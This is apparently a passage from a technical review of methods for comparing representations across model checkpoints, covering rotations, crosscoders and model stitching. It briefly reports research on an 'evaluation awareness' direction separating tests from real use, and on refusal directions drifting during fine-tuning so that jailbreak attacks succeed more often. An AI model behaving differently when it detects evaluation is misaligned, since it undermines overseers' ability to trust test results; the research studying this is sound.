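Other comparisons of separate models also show that a rotation captures much, but not all, of the relationship between their activations. Zhou and colleagues aligned models trained on different languages and found that a rotation worked at every layer, and best in the middle layers. At the eighth layer, the nearest vector for 98% of English sentences was that of their French translation. The remaining error was spread over many directions, mostly outside those in which the target model's activations varied most.

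*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares models through their Jacobians, which describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its activations. Across several kinds of language and image models, a rotation recovered 81% to 92% of the best linear map's steering effect. The best linear map sometimes had only part of the effect of the target model's own vector, so these percentages overstate how interchangeable the models are.

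Normalisation alone can't explain why a rotation works so well. It makes the angles within each model meaningful, but it can't make two independently trained models have the same angles. In the same study, a rotation still recovered as large a share as before when a function that works differently replaced the normalisation in a small image model. The similarity between models' angles must therefore come at least partly from what the models learn.

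### Comparing models of different sizes

A rotation can only map between spaces of the same width. To align a small model with a larger one, researchers can add zeros to the smaller model's vectors or compress both models' activations to the same number of dimensions, then fit the rotation R as usual.

Any orthogonal map preserves the small model's geometry, even one fitted to randomly shuffled pairs of inputs. Checking that the geometry is unchanged, for example that related subjects still form the same clusters, therefore can't reveal a bad alignment. If the activations were compressed first, the check can detect distortion from the compression, but still not a bad alignment.

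A useful check compares the mapped vectors with the larger model's vectors for the same held-out inputs. Rotation preserves distances, so three inputs that form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 in the small model will still form one after any rotation, even a badly fitted one. The check tests whether the triangle's corners land near the larger model's vectors for those three inputs, and whether they land closer than they would after a fit to shuffled inputs.

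### Directions after pretraining

Developers train most language models further after pretraining, usually first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with methods that reward better answers. Researchers have mostly measured how this further training changes particular directions in activation space, not the whole space.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked a direction that separates tests from ordinary use in the open Olmo 3 models. They computed it by averaging the differences in activations between the prompts in 16 pairs, where one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. After supervised fine-tuning, the direction's cosine with its counterpart in the base model was 0.72 (44 degrees) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34 degrees) for the 32-billion-parameter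 one. Across the two later stages, preference training and reasoning training, the cosine never fell below 0.998 (less than 4 degrees).

The 44 degrees is the movement of a single direction. It happens to match McCann's figure for nearly all of a pretraining run, which is an average over all 512 axes. In the later stages the direction stayed almost fixed, but adding it to the activations had a larger effect on the model's behaviour after each stage, in a narrower set of layers. A map between activation spaces would not detect this kind of change.

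A direction can also turn because the whole space does. Tsatsos found that distillation, here fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, turned the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". These control directions turned by similar amounts, and the direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in all four model families. These results are consistent with a general change in the space, but only a fitted rotation could show whether all the directions turned together.

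The old probes separated safe from unsafe prompts better than these angles suggest. If the direction had only turned, they should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe achieved, but they kept 88% to 98%. Movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its output, and some of the turning was probably of this kind.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, often changes activations much less than distillation does. Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. For each prompt, their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. However, the direction studied in *Beyond Fixed Directions* turned by about 63 degrees during reinforcement learning.

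Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining with reinforcement learning more directly in *Capsule Lens*. For each concept, they scaled the activation vectors from a set of examples to length 1 and used the direction of their average as the concept's axis. When they pretrained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the axes rotated substantially at all five layers they examined. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, with reinforcement learning, the axes moved mainly in the last layer. The cosine there fell by about 0.026, a turn of about 13 degrees.

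In a third experiment, they trained a small language model on 500 mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 51.2% to 53.6%. Most of the 18 concepts they tracked hardly changed at any layer. The clearest exception was "minute". In the last layer, its axis barely moved, but its examples became more tightly grouped, and the largest angle between an example and the axis fell from 73 to 66 degrees.

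Tang and colleagues' axes may be too insensitive to show that concepts stayed in place. Activation vectors often share a large component, which their method includes in every axis. Taking the difference between two means would cancel it. Suppose the shared component has length 10 and a concept adds a perpendicular component of length 1. If training turns the concept's component by 90 degrees, the average activation moves from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.99, so the axis turns by only 8 degrees.

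Tang and colleagues' validation suggests that this problem affected the Qwen2-VL experiment. They fitted a region around each concept's axis and calculated how often an activation inside it belonged to the concept, using equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. For Qwen2-VL, the rate was barely above 50%, so the regions for different concepts overlapped almost completely. The model's axes could therefore have remained steady even if the differences between concepts had changed.

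Drift in a direction matters more if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied the direction that separates malicious from benign requests. This direction strongly affects whether a chat model refuses. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed the direction at several checkpoints. It drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data, and strongly in the layers near the output.

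To test whether the drift made the models less safe, Du and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalized changes in the activations' components along the original refusal direction. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the success rate of attacks on LLaMA 2 from 6% to 61%. With a strong penalty early in training, the rate was 20%, and the model did just as well on the reasoning task. The penalty also reduced the drift, which supports a causal link. However, it acts on the activations themselves, so it could have preserved refusals by keeping the activations in a form that later layers could still use, and the steadier direction could have been a side effect.

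### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A single rotation can't describe features that turn by different amounts, so some researchers track features individually. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) measured the cosine between each autoencoder feature's direction at earlier checkpoints of Pythia-410m and its final direction. The features approached their final directions in phases. But a cosine in the original coordinates doesn't show whether a feature moved relative to the others or turned with the whole space.

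Matching features between checkpoints is also error-prone, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint number their features differently and may learn partly different ones even from the same activations. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once.

1. It takes the activation vectors x_A and x_B of the same token and computes one list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(x_A E_A + x_B E_B + b). E_A and E_B are separate encoder matrices, and b is a shared offset.
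2. It reconstructs x_A as f D_A + c_A and x_B as f D_B + c_B. Each feature therefore has one strength for the token but two directions, a row of D_A and a row of D_B.
3. Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty on the strengths. The penalty multiplies each strength by the combined length of the feature's two directions, which encourages the crosscoder to use few features for each token.

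A crosscoder needs no fitted rotation because it has separate matrices for each checkpoint, and these can account for the rotation themselves. Suppose a rotation R turns checkpoint B's activations from x_B to x_B R. Replacing E_B with Rᵀ E_B leaves every feature strength unchanged, because R and Rᵀ cancel. Replacing D_B with D_B R and c_B with c_B R rotates the reconstruction to match. The error and the lengths of the feature directions don't change, so the rotated solution is as good as the original. Unlike a Procrustes map, the crosscoder can also turn each feature by a different amount.

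The lengths of a feature's two directions show how strongly it appears at each checkpoint. The relative decoder norm is the length at B divided by the sum of the lengths at A and B. It is 0 for a feature found only at A, 1 for one found only at B, and 0.5 for one that is equally strong at both. Growth between checkpoints can distort this score. A feature that becomes ten times as strong scores 10/11, or 0.91, which is close to the score of a new feature. If the whole stream doubles in size and isn't rescaled first, every unchanged feature scores about 0.67.

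Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, using checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, two or three at a time. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose verbs that agree with their subjects, instead of relying on lengths. A feature's effect is the change in the model's preference for the correct word over the wrong one when the feature's strength is set to zero. They estimated these effects from gradients, which is faster than removing features one by one but doesn't guarantee that the effects are causal. They then divided the absolute size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute sizes across the checkpoints.

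The table shows some of the features they found.

| What the feature detects | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features often responded to particular fragments, and later ones more often to grammatical categories. The model performed well at both the 4-billion-token and 286-billion-token checkpoints, and its accuracy had stopped improving. The two checkpoints shared many important features, but others were still specific to one of them.

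Because the shares use the absolute sizes of the effects, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5 at each, the same as a feature that helps equally at both. Checking the signs of the original effects would separate these cases.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. They connect this to earlier evidence that transformers learn the statistics of text first and features second. *Learning to Read Out* applied a crosscoder to the unembedding matrix rather than to activations. Each token's row in that matrix determines how the final residual stream affects the token's score, so a feature there is a direction that raises or lowers the scores of a group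 of tokens together. A feature keeps the same index across training, though its direction, strength and group of tokens can all change.

Crosscoders can miss information that the model uses, especially when the checkpoints are far apart in training, which is when an alignment would be most useful. Replacing Pythia's activations with Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder reconstructions usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of up to 22%. For distant checkpoints, the increase in loss reached about 0.35, or 42% in perplexity, and more of the features never fired.

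A feature that two checkpoints share may also have different causes in each. The crosscoder computes each feature's strength from both checkpoints' activations together, and its training favours features that help to reconstruct both. It could therefore use a single feature for two checkpoints that recognise harmful requests in different ways, as long as they usually agree on the training text.

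## How does stitching work, and when does it mislead?

A map fitted between two checkpoints shows how closely the first checkpoint's activations can approximate the second's, but not whether the approximation is good enough for the second checkpoint's later layers to work. Stitching tests this by running those layers on the mapped activations and measuring how well the combined network performs. The result depends heavily on how researchers fit the map, and the most common method can successfully join networks that have almost nothing in common.

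### The stitched model and its penalty

The network that supplies the lower layers is the sender, f, and the one that supplies the upper layers is the receiver, g. Write f≤i(x) for the sender's activations after layer i on an input x, and g>j for the function that the receiver's layers after layer j compute. The stitched model is

h(x) = g>j(T(f≤i(x))),

where T is the stitching layer. All the weights of f and g stay frozen, and only T is adjustable. With two checkpoints, i and j are normally the same layer, and there are two stitched models to build: A's lower layers under B's upper layers, and the reverse.

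Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the stitched model's loss with the best possible T, minus the receiver's own loss. If the receiver mislabels 7% of test images and the stitched model 9%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's lower layers work at least as well in the stitched model as the receiver's own lower layers did in the receiver. Training may not find the best T, so measured penalties tend to be too high.

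The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose where to cut. In a transformer, the natural place is between layers, where the residual stream holds everything the later layers will receive. A cut inside a layer would have to deal with two vectors, the layer's partial result and the stream that bypasses it.
2. Choose what kind of map T may be.
3. Measure the receiver's own loss on held-out data.
4. Fit T on training data.
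5. Measure the stitched model's loss on the same held-out data and subtract the receiver's.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the controls described below.

The stitching map T has to be flexible enough to undo a change of coordinates, but too weak to solve the task alone. Most researchers use an affine map and apply the same one at every token or, in image networks, at every position in the image. At width 512, an affine map has 262,656 parameters, about twice as many as a rotation. Bansal and colleagues wanted a T that could be merged into a neighbouring layer, so that the stitched model would have the same architecture as its parents. In a transformer, normalisation generally allows this merge only if T is a scaled rotation.

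Bansal and colleagues found that if the receiver's upper layers are also trained, they can learn the task again almost from scratch, and the test can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. The identity stitch is the other extreme, with no T. It fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, so it is mainly useful between stages of a single training run.

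Three controls help to interpret the penalty.

- **Self-stitch.** The same network is both sender and receiver, cut at one layer. Leaving the activations unchanged would give a penalty of zero. A positive penalty therefore means that the fitting went wrong, and a negative one means that T has learned part of the task.
- **Untrained sender.** The sender has random weights. If it stitches well, a trained sender's success at the same layer is weak evidence that the two networks learned similar things.
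- **Reverse direction.** The networks swap roles. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that stitching is often asymmetric, because one network may have discarded information that the other kept. Success in one direction therefore can't show that two networks are equivalent.

### Which networks could be joined?

After Lenc and Vedaldi's first experiments, Bansal and colleagues extended stitching to networks trained in quite different ways. They mostly used ResNets, image classifiers whose blocks add their output to a running total, as a transformer's layers do. The networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) or ImageNet (1,000 classes).

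| Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from different random weights | Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | Penalty of up to about 3 points |
| Trained without labels, apart from a simple final classifier | Ordinary ImageNet classifier | Penalty of up to about 5 points |
| Trained only to tell animals from objects, or with up to half the labels randomised | Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | First half of the layers about as good as the receiver's |
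| Trained on 25,000 images | Trained on 10,000 images | Accuracy improved |
| Wider network | Narrower network | Accuracy improved |
| Trained for 160 passes through the data | Trained for 80 passes | Accuracy improved |

The improvements are the most surprising results. A weaker network's upper layers performed better with input from a network trained on more images than with their own, even though that network could have learned features they had no way of using. Width helped in only one direction, since a narrower network's lower layers did not improve a wider network.

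The comparison of training times is the closest to comparing checkpoints. A network trained for 160 epochs remained compatible with the upper layers of one trained for 80, and lower layers settled earlier than higher ones. The paper's main text describes the networks as stages of one run, but its appendix could also mean that they were separate runs of different lengths. The result would be more surprising for separate runs, because they don't start with shared coordinates.

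Bansal and colleagues also point out an advantage of stitching over similarity scores such as CKA. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a network's activations lowers its CKA with other networks, even though the useful information is unchanged. A stitching layer can discard the noise. When they compared networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0 at some layers, yet the better-trained network's lower layers still worked when stitched to the weaker network's upper layers.

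They concluded that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and that more data, width or training gives better versions of them. Their untrained-sender control supports this only for the later layers, where an untrained sender had a high stitching penalty. In the early layers, an untrained sender stitched about as well as a trained one, so successful stitching there is weak evidence of what training produced.

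### Two ways to fit the stitching layer

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways of choosing T.

Direct matching fits a map T so that the mapped activations resemble the receiver's own. It minimises ‖T(f≤i(x)) − g≤j(x)‖² over a set of inputs, which is the same problem as fitting an affine or Procrustes map between two activation spaces. The fit does not use the receiver's upper layers, which run only when the stitched model is tested.

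Task-loss matching trains T by gradient descent to reduce the stitched model's prediction error on the training inputs. The gradient passes through the receiver's frozen upper layers, so T can exploit anything those layers respond to. The target for each input can be the true label or the receiver's own output. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two targets gave very similar results.

They compared the methods on three image classifiers, joining pairs trained from different random weights. With task-loss matching, the stitched models were nearly as accurate as the receiver at most layers. The worst stitch, after the first layer of a 20-layer ResNet, kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

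One reason for such a collapse is that least squares shrinks uncertain predictions. Suppose a receiver neuron fires only when one coordinate exceeds 1, and the sender's best predictor of that coordinate has a correlation of 0.3 with it. If both have variance 1, direct matching multiplies the predictor by 0.3, so a value of 3 becomes 0.9 and the neuron does not fire. Task-loss matching can multiply by 1 instead, which increases the squared error but lets the neuron fire.

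Task-loss matching therefore seemed the better method and became the usual one. In practice, gradient descent can get stuck with a poor T, a problem that Csiszárik and colleagues largely avoided by starting from the direct-matching solution.

### Late layers that fit early ones

Most early studies joined only corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10. For every ordered pair, they used task-loss matching to join every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They expected each sender layer to work best at about the same depth in the receiver.

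Each sender layer stitched well into the receiver at the same relative depth and at every earlier depth. Activations from near the end of one network could be fed into another near its start and still produce accurate labels, even though the receiver's early blocks normally process something much closer to the raw image. Untrained networks mostly stitched badly, so the stitching map T was not learning the whole task by itself.

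Hernandez and colleagues propose two explanations. Late activations may still contain everything the receiver needs, which for this task could be as little as the image's class. Alternatively, T may produce activations that the receiver never normally encounters but that happen to trigger the right label. They tested the second explanation by comparing the mapped activations with the receiver's own. The mapped activations were usually further from the receiver's own than those from direct matching, but the difference was too small to show whether the second explanation is correct.

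Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested it more directly. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a separate network to distinguish the layer's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. They ran these detectors on the output of T. With task-loss matching, the detectors could usually tell this output from normal activations almost perfectly, even when the stitched model was highly accurate. With direct matching, accurate stitched models also had normal-looking activations.

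They also checked whether stitching could identify the right layer, using ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Within a single network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between separately trained networks, it should be the layer in the same position, as in Kornblith and colleagues' test. The table shows how often each method chose correctly.

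| Method | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, different networks | Transformer, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by squared error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

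When similarity was measured by task-loss matching, most layers of a transformer were more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Training T caused this, because Balogh and Jelasity always started training from the direct-matching solution, which had passed the test that each layer be most similar to itself. When stitches between almost any two layers are nearly as accurate as the receiver, small differences in accuracy determine which stitch scores highest, and those differences no longer reflect what the layers do.

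Direct matching's perfect score within a network is weak evidence for the method, because leaving a layer's activations unchanged matches the layer to itself with zero error. Comparing different networks is a harder test, and for transformers, direct matching scored by accuracy did barely better than guessing. This may be because neighbouring transformer layers are too alike for any method to tell apart easily, since even CKA scored only 35%. Still, the evidence that direct matching identifies layers well comes mainly from ResNets.

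Direct matching did better in another test, in which Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe on each set of activations and checked whether larger differences in probe accuracy went with worse stitches. Across three image datasets and both kinds of network, the rank correlations for direct matching were between 0.86 and 0.98. This supports direct matching as a measure of whether the same classes are readable from two sets of activations. The experiment didn't test whether the networks recognise those classes in the same way.

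### Joining a colour classifier to a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks known to use different information. They added coloured backgrounds to images of handwritten digits, then trained one ResNet (the receiver) to name the digit and another (the sender) to name the colour. The receiver's training images paired digits and colours at random, so it had to rely on shape. The sender's labels depended only on colour.

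They then fitted T by task-loss matching on images in which each digit always had the same colour, so either cue gave the right answer. The digit network was 97.8% accurate alone and 99.9% accurate with the colour network's lower layers. By the usual criterion, the colour network's representation was both compatible with the digit network's and better than it.

The colour network's lower layers could still have passed on the digit's shape, so Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with patches of colour that contained no digits. The sender was trained on these patches and the receiver only on grey digits. The stitched model classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every cut, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on grey digits.

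They also tried more extreme combinations. The table shows the range of accuracies from the earliest cut to the last, along with the receiver's accuracy without stitching.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched accuracy | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier, which relies on texture | Classifier trained on images with misleading texture | 58% to 74% | 60% |
| The same two networks, reversed | | 11% to 49% | 76% |
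| ImageNet classifier, on ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 15% to 88% | 78% |
| Random clusters of noise, with no network | ImageNet classifier | 4% to 100% | 76% |

The noise experiment replaced a sender's activations with random vectors. Each of the 1,000 classes had its own random vector, and adding a little random variation to it produced the examples. The receiver failed to classify them at the two earliest cuts, but at later cuts it classified 97% to 100% correctly.

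The flexibility of affine maps helps to explain this. An affine map can send a set of points almost anywhere if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are points. If a sender maps its inputs to ten tight clusters, one for each class, T can send each cluster to a place that the receiver labels correctly, whatever caused the inputs to cluster. Consistent with this, Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they spread the clusters out, and that two noise clusters were even easier to stitch into the ImageNet network than 1,000 were.

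T can even swap classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier into itself but shifted the labels, so that the stitched model had to call a 0 a 1, a 1 a 2, and so on. This worked at the later cuts, where T could map the sender's activations for one digit to activations that the receiver classified as the next.

The birdsong and noise experiments matter less for comparing checkpoints than the first colour experiment does. In those two, T learned a new task, such as giving birdsong labels to photographs, and the receiver served mainly as a complicated fixed probe. The first colour experiment is much closer to normal use, because T was fitted on data that both networks could classify. Two checkpoints that use different cues could pass a stitching test in the same way if the cues usually agree.

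The usual controls would have caught some of these problems. When Smith and colleagues stitched the digit network into itself using the images with matching colours, its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, so T had learned more than a change of coordinates, perhaps by using the colours. Untrained senders also stitched successfully in several of their settings. A probe on an untrained ResNet could identify 83% to 98% of grey digits, depending on the layer, because random layers preserve much of the difference between simple images.

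Negative penalties are also unreliable evidence that one representation is better than another, because two networks can each improve the other. The network trained on colour patches alone improved the digit network from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit network improved the colour-patch network from 68.6% to 98.5%.

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, usually far more than its residual stream has dimensions. T can't send every token's cluster to an arbitrary place, so this kind of false success should be harder to produce. Most of the experiments that expose false successes used ten-class image tasks, and they don't show how often the problem would arise with next-token prediction.

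### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Direct matching is the simplest response to these findings, because it stops T from producing activations that never occur in the receiver. But it doesn't solve the problem of cues that agree. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on copies of the same images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. The second network relied almost entirely on the pixels and did little better than chance without them. Yet it stitched well into the ordinary network at the deepest layers when the images included the pixels, even with direct matching. At those layers both networks had already sorted the images by class, so their activations could match even though the networks had relied on different cues.

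Their solution is to fit T on images that the sender cannot distinguish from the originals but that the receiver may see differently.

1. Take a training image x and record the sender's activations at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it, pixel by pixel, until the sender's activations are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
3. Fit T so that the stitched model's response to x′ matches the receiver's own response to x′.
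4. Test the stitched model on ordinary images.

Suppose the sender detects only colour, the receiver detects only shape, and x is a 0 on a red background. To the sender, a red image with meaningless scribbles is equivalent to x, but the receiver might classify the scribbles as an 8. The stitching map T then learns to turn the sender's activations for red into activations that make the receiver answer 8, so the stitched model gives the wrong answer for a real 0 on a red background. If both networks detected shape, any image equivalent to x for the sender would have to preserve the features they share, and T would learn a useful map.

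The true label can't be the target in step 3, because x′ has the same label as x, and that label contains no information about how the receiver processes x′. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried three targets that contain this information: the receiver's output, its activations at the cut, and its activations at the cut and several later layers. They scored each stitched model by how closely its class probabilities agreed with the receiver's.

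With all three targets, agreement between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. It fell more gradually for a network trained without labels, and more gradually still for one that differed only in its random starting weights. The method also largely stopped T from using pixel cues that were absent from both networks' training data. In ordinary stitching, T used those cues with every objective.

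The new method also changed an earlier conclusion about robust networks, those trained on images altered to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust and non-robust networks have similar representations. The new method found substantial differences between them, and it found that robust networks resembled each other more than non-robust ones did.

A low score is still hard to interpret. The fitted images start as noise and may look nothing like real photographs, so two networks that use the same cues on real images can respond differently to the fitted ones. This could be why networks that differed only in their random starting weights lost some agreement, and why robust networks, which react less to small changes, scored higher. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true functional similarity to check the scores against.

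The method also failed one basic test on a large vision transformer. A network stitched into itself should have kept its own outputs perfectly, but agreement dropped substantially when the receiver's output was the target. The experiments cover only image classifiers. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't change gradually as pixels can, so step 2 would need a different search method or would have to adjust the token embeddings.

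### The loss that remains in language models

Chen and colleagues stitched language models by direct matching, fitting affine maps to minimise the squared error between the mapped activations and the receiver's own. They did this partly to save computation, since training on next-token prediction would have required passing gradients through the upper halves of both models. They joined models of different sizes from the same family near the middle of the network, or about three quarters of the way up for Gemma, and measured the loss on web text. The table gives losses in nats per token, with the penalty calculated from their figures.

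| Sender | Receiver | Sender's own loss | Receiver's own loss | Stitched loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
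| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals. That is fair for some pairs but too favorable for others. A penalty of 0.21 nats raises perplexity by 23%, and a penalty of 0.92 nats multiplies it by 2.5. The penalty for joining Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M is nearly twice the difference in loss between the two models.

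All six stitched models also did worse than both of the models they came from, although in one case only by 0.01 nats. In the image experiments, by contrast, better senders improved weaker receivers. The fitting method could explain the difference. Direct matching trains T to reproduce the receiver's own activations, so a perfect T would give a penalty of zero. Only task-loss matching trains T to push the penalty below zero.

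In another test, Chen and colleagues mapped a small model's activations into the larger model's space and back, then ran the small model's upper layers. The loss rose by less than 1%. This small increase shows that the two maps nearly undo each other, as they were explicitly trained to do. It isn't evidence that the models are compatible, because the activations never pass through any of the larger model's layers.

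### Why a failed stitch is ambiguous

A large penalty may mean that the sender lacks information the receiver needs. For the Pythia models, this is plausible when the smaller one is the sender. But the penalty was also substantial when the larger model fed into the smaller one's upper layers, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The map may be too restricted. For example, no affine T can compute the product of two values that the sender stores separately, and a rotation can't correct for stretching. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, affine maps gave the highest similarity, followed by scaled rotations and then plain rotations.

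A good T may also exist that the fitting failed to find. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise clusters into one image classifier several times, changing only T's random starting values, the accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. When they stitched a network into itself with a moderately strong penalty on large weights in T, accuracy fell to 23% at one cut, although leaving the activations unchanged would have given nearly 100%. A self-stitch with the same settings can expose such failures, but it is easier than joining two different networks, so success doesn't guarantee that the fitting will work for them.

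A stitched model can have low accuracy because the sender is worse at the task. The network trained on images with misleading texture reached only 49% when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet classifier, but it was also much less accurate than that classifier on its own. Comparing the stitched model's accuracy with the sender's as well as the receiver's helps to identify such cases.

Two checkpoints of the same model have the same width, number of layers and vocabulary, so it is clear which layers correspond, and a difference in stream width can't cause a failure. The problems with fitting T remain, but direct matching and task-loss matching tend to fail in opposite ways, so running both narrows down the possible explanations.

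| Direct matching | Task-loss matching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The receiver can use the sender's activations in roughly their usual form, though the two checkpoints may rely on different cues |
| Fails | Works | Either least squares lost something the receiver needs, or T is producing activations the receiver never normally sees |
| Works | Fails | The training of T went wrong, since it could have started from the direct-matching solution |
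| Fails | Fails | Probably no map of the chosen kind works, provided that the self-stitch succeeded and several restarts gave the same result |

Balogh and Jelasity similarly point out that task-loss matching's successes are unreliable but its failures are informative, because it accepts any activations that produce the right answer. When direct matching fails and task-loss matching works, a detector like theirs can show whether T's output lies within the receiver's normal range. If it does, the receiver can probably use the sender's information, which would make the failure of direct matching a false negative.

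## What have stitches between stages of training shown?

Most of the stitches described so far joined networks that started from different random weights, so they needed a fitted map. Researchers can often leave out the map when two checkpoints come from the same run or when one is a fine-tuned version of the other. This is called an identity stitch, and it amounts to copying the first layers of one checkpoint into the other. With language models, researchers have used identity stitches mainly to find which layers carry the changes made by post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant.

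### Why related checkpoints often fit together

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, with the same coordinates, so an identity stitch between the two would work perfectly before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning then usually changes the weights only slightly. Figures in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) imply that reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, changed the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model by only about 0.07% of their overall size. Small turns in a feature's direction do little harm to a stitch. After a 10-degree turn, a layer that reads along the old direction still receives 98% of the signal.

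Checkpoints with a shared ancestor don't always fit together well. Tsatsos found that distillation turned some directions by more than 30 degrees, so each pair is worth checking. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) checked Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two open models with 32 layers each. Every hybrid of a base model and its fine-tuned version still predicted ordinary text well, with a perplexity of 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. Laubrock also cites the similarity of the activations, with a CKA of 0.97 or higher between base and fine-tuned checkpoints at the tokens of the texts being judged.

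The perplexity check is much better evidence than CKA. CKA ignores rotation, so it could equal 1 for two checkpoints that an identity stitch can't join. Laubrock notes that it is also biased upward here, with only 238 texts and about 4,000 dimensions. CKA was as low as 0.44 at the position where the model gives its answer, and the hybrids still worked.

### Resetting one layer to an earlier state

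Mixing weights from different stages of one training run goes back at least to Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*. They saved image classifiers after every pass through the training data, then returned a single layer of the finished network to its weights from an earlier pass and measured the error without retraining. This is an identity stitch with two joins, because the old layer receives activations from the fully trained layers below it and passes its output to those above.

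Zhang and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to recognise handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time. Returning the first layer to its random starting weights ruined the predictions, but returning any later layer to its starting weights did little harm. Giving any layer new random weights instead reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

A layer's starting weights contain no more information about digits than fresh random weights do. But the rest of the network learned while connected to the starting weights, and it can apparently still use their output. So a common origin can make two sets of weights compatible even when one set is untrained. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict whether the network still worked after the layer was reset to its starting weights, so small weight changes are only part of the explanation.

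Resets did less harm in ResNets. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, resetting one block raised the error from 34.7% to 38.5% on average, and in a 152-layer ResNet from 31.7% to 32.4%. These averages leave out the first block of each stage, which was often more sensitive. However, when resetting a block did little harm, giving it fresh random weights usually did little harm too, probably because most of the signal bypasses any single block. Transformers have the same bypass, so a layer's old and new versions may do quite different things even if resetting the layer does no harm.

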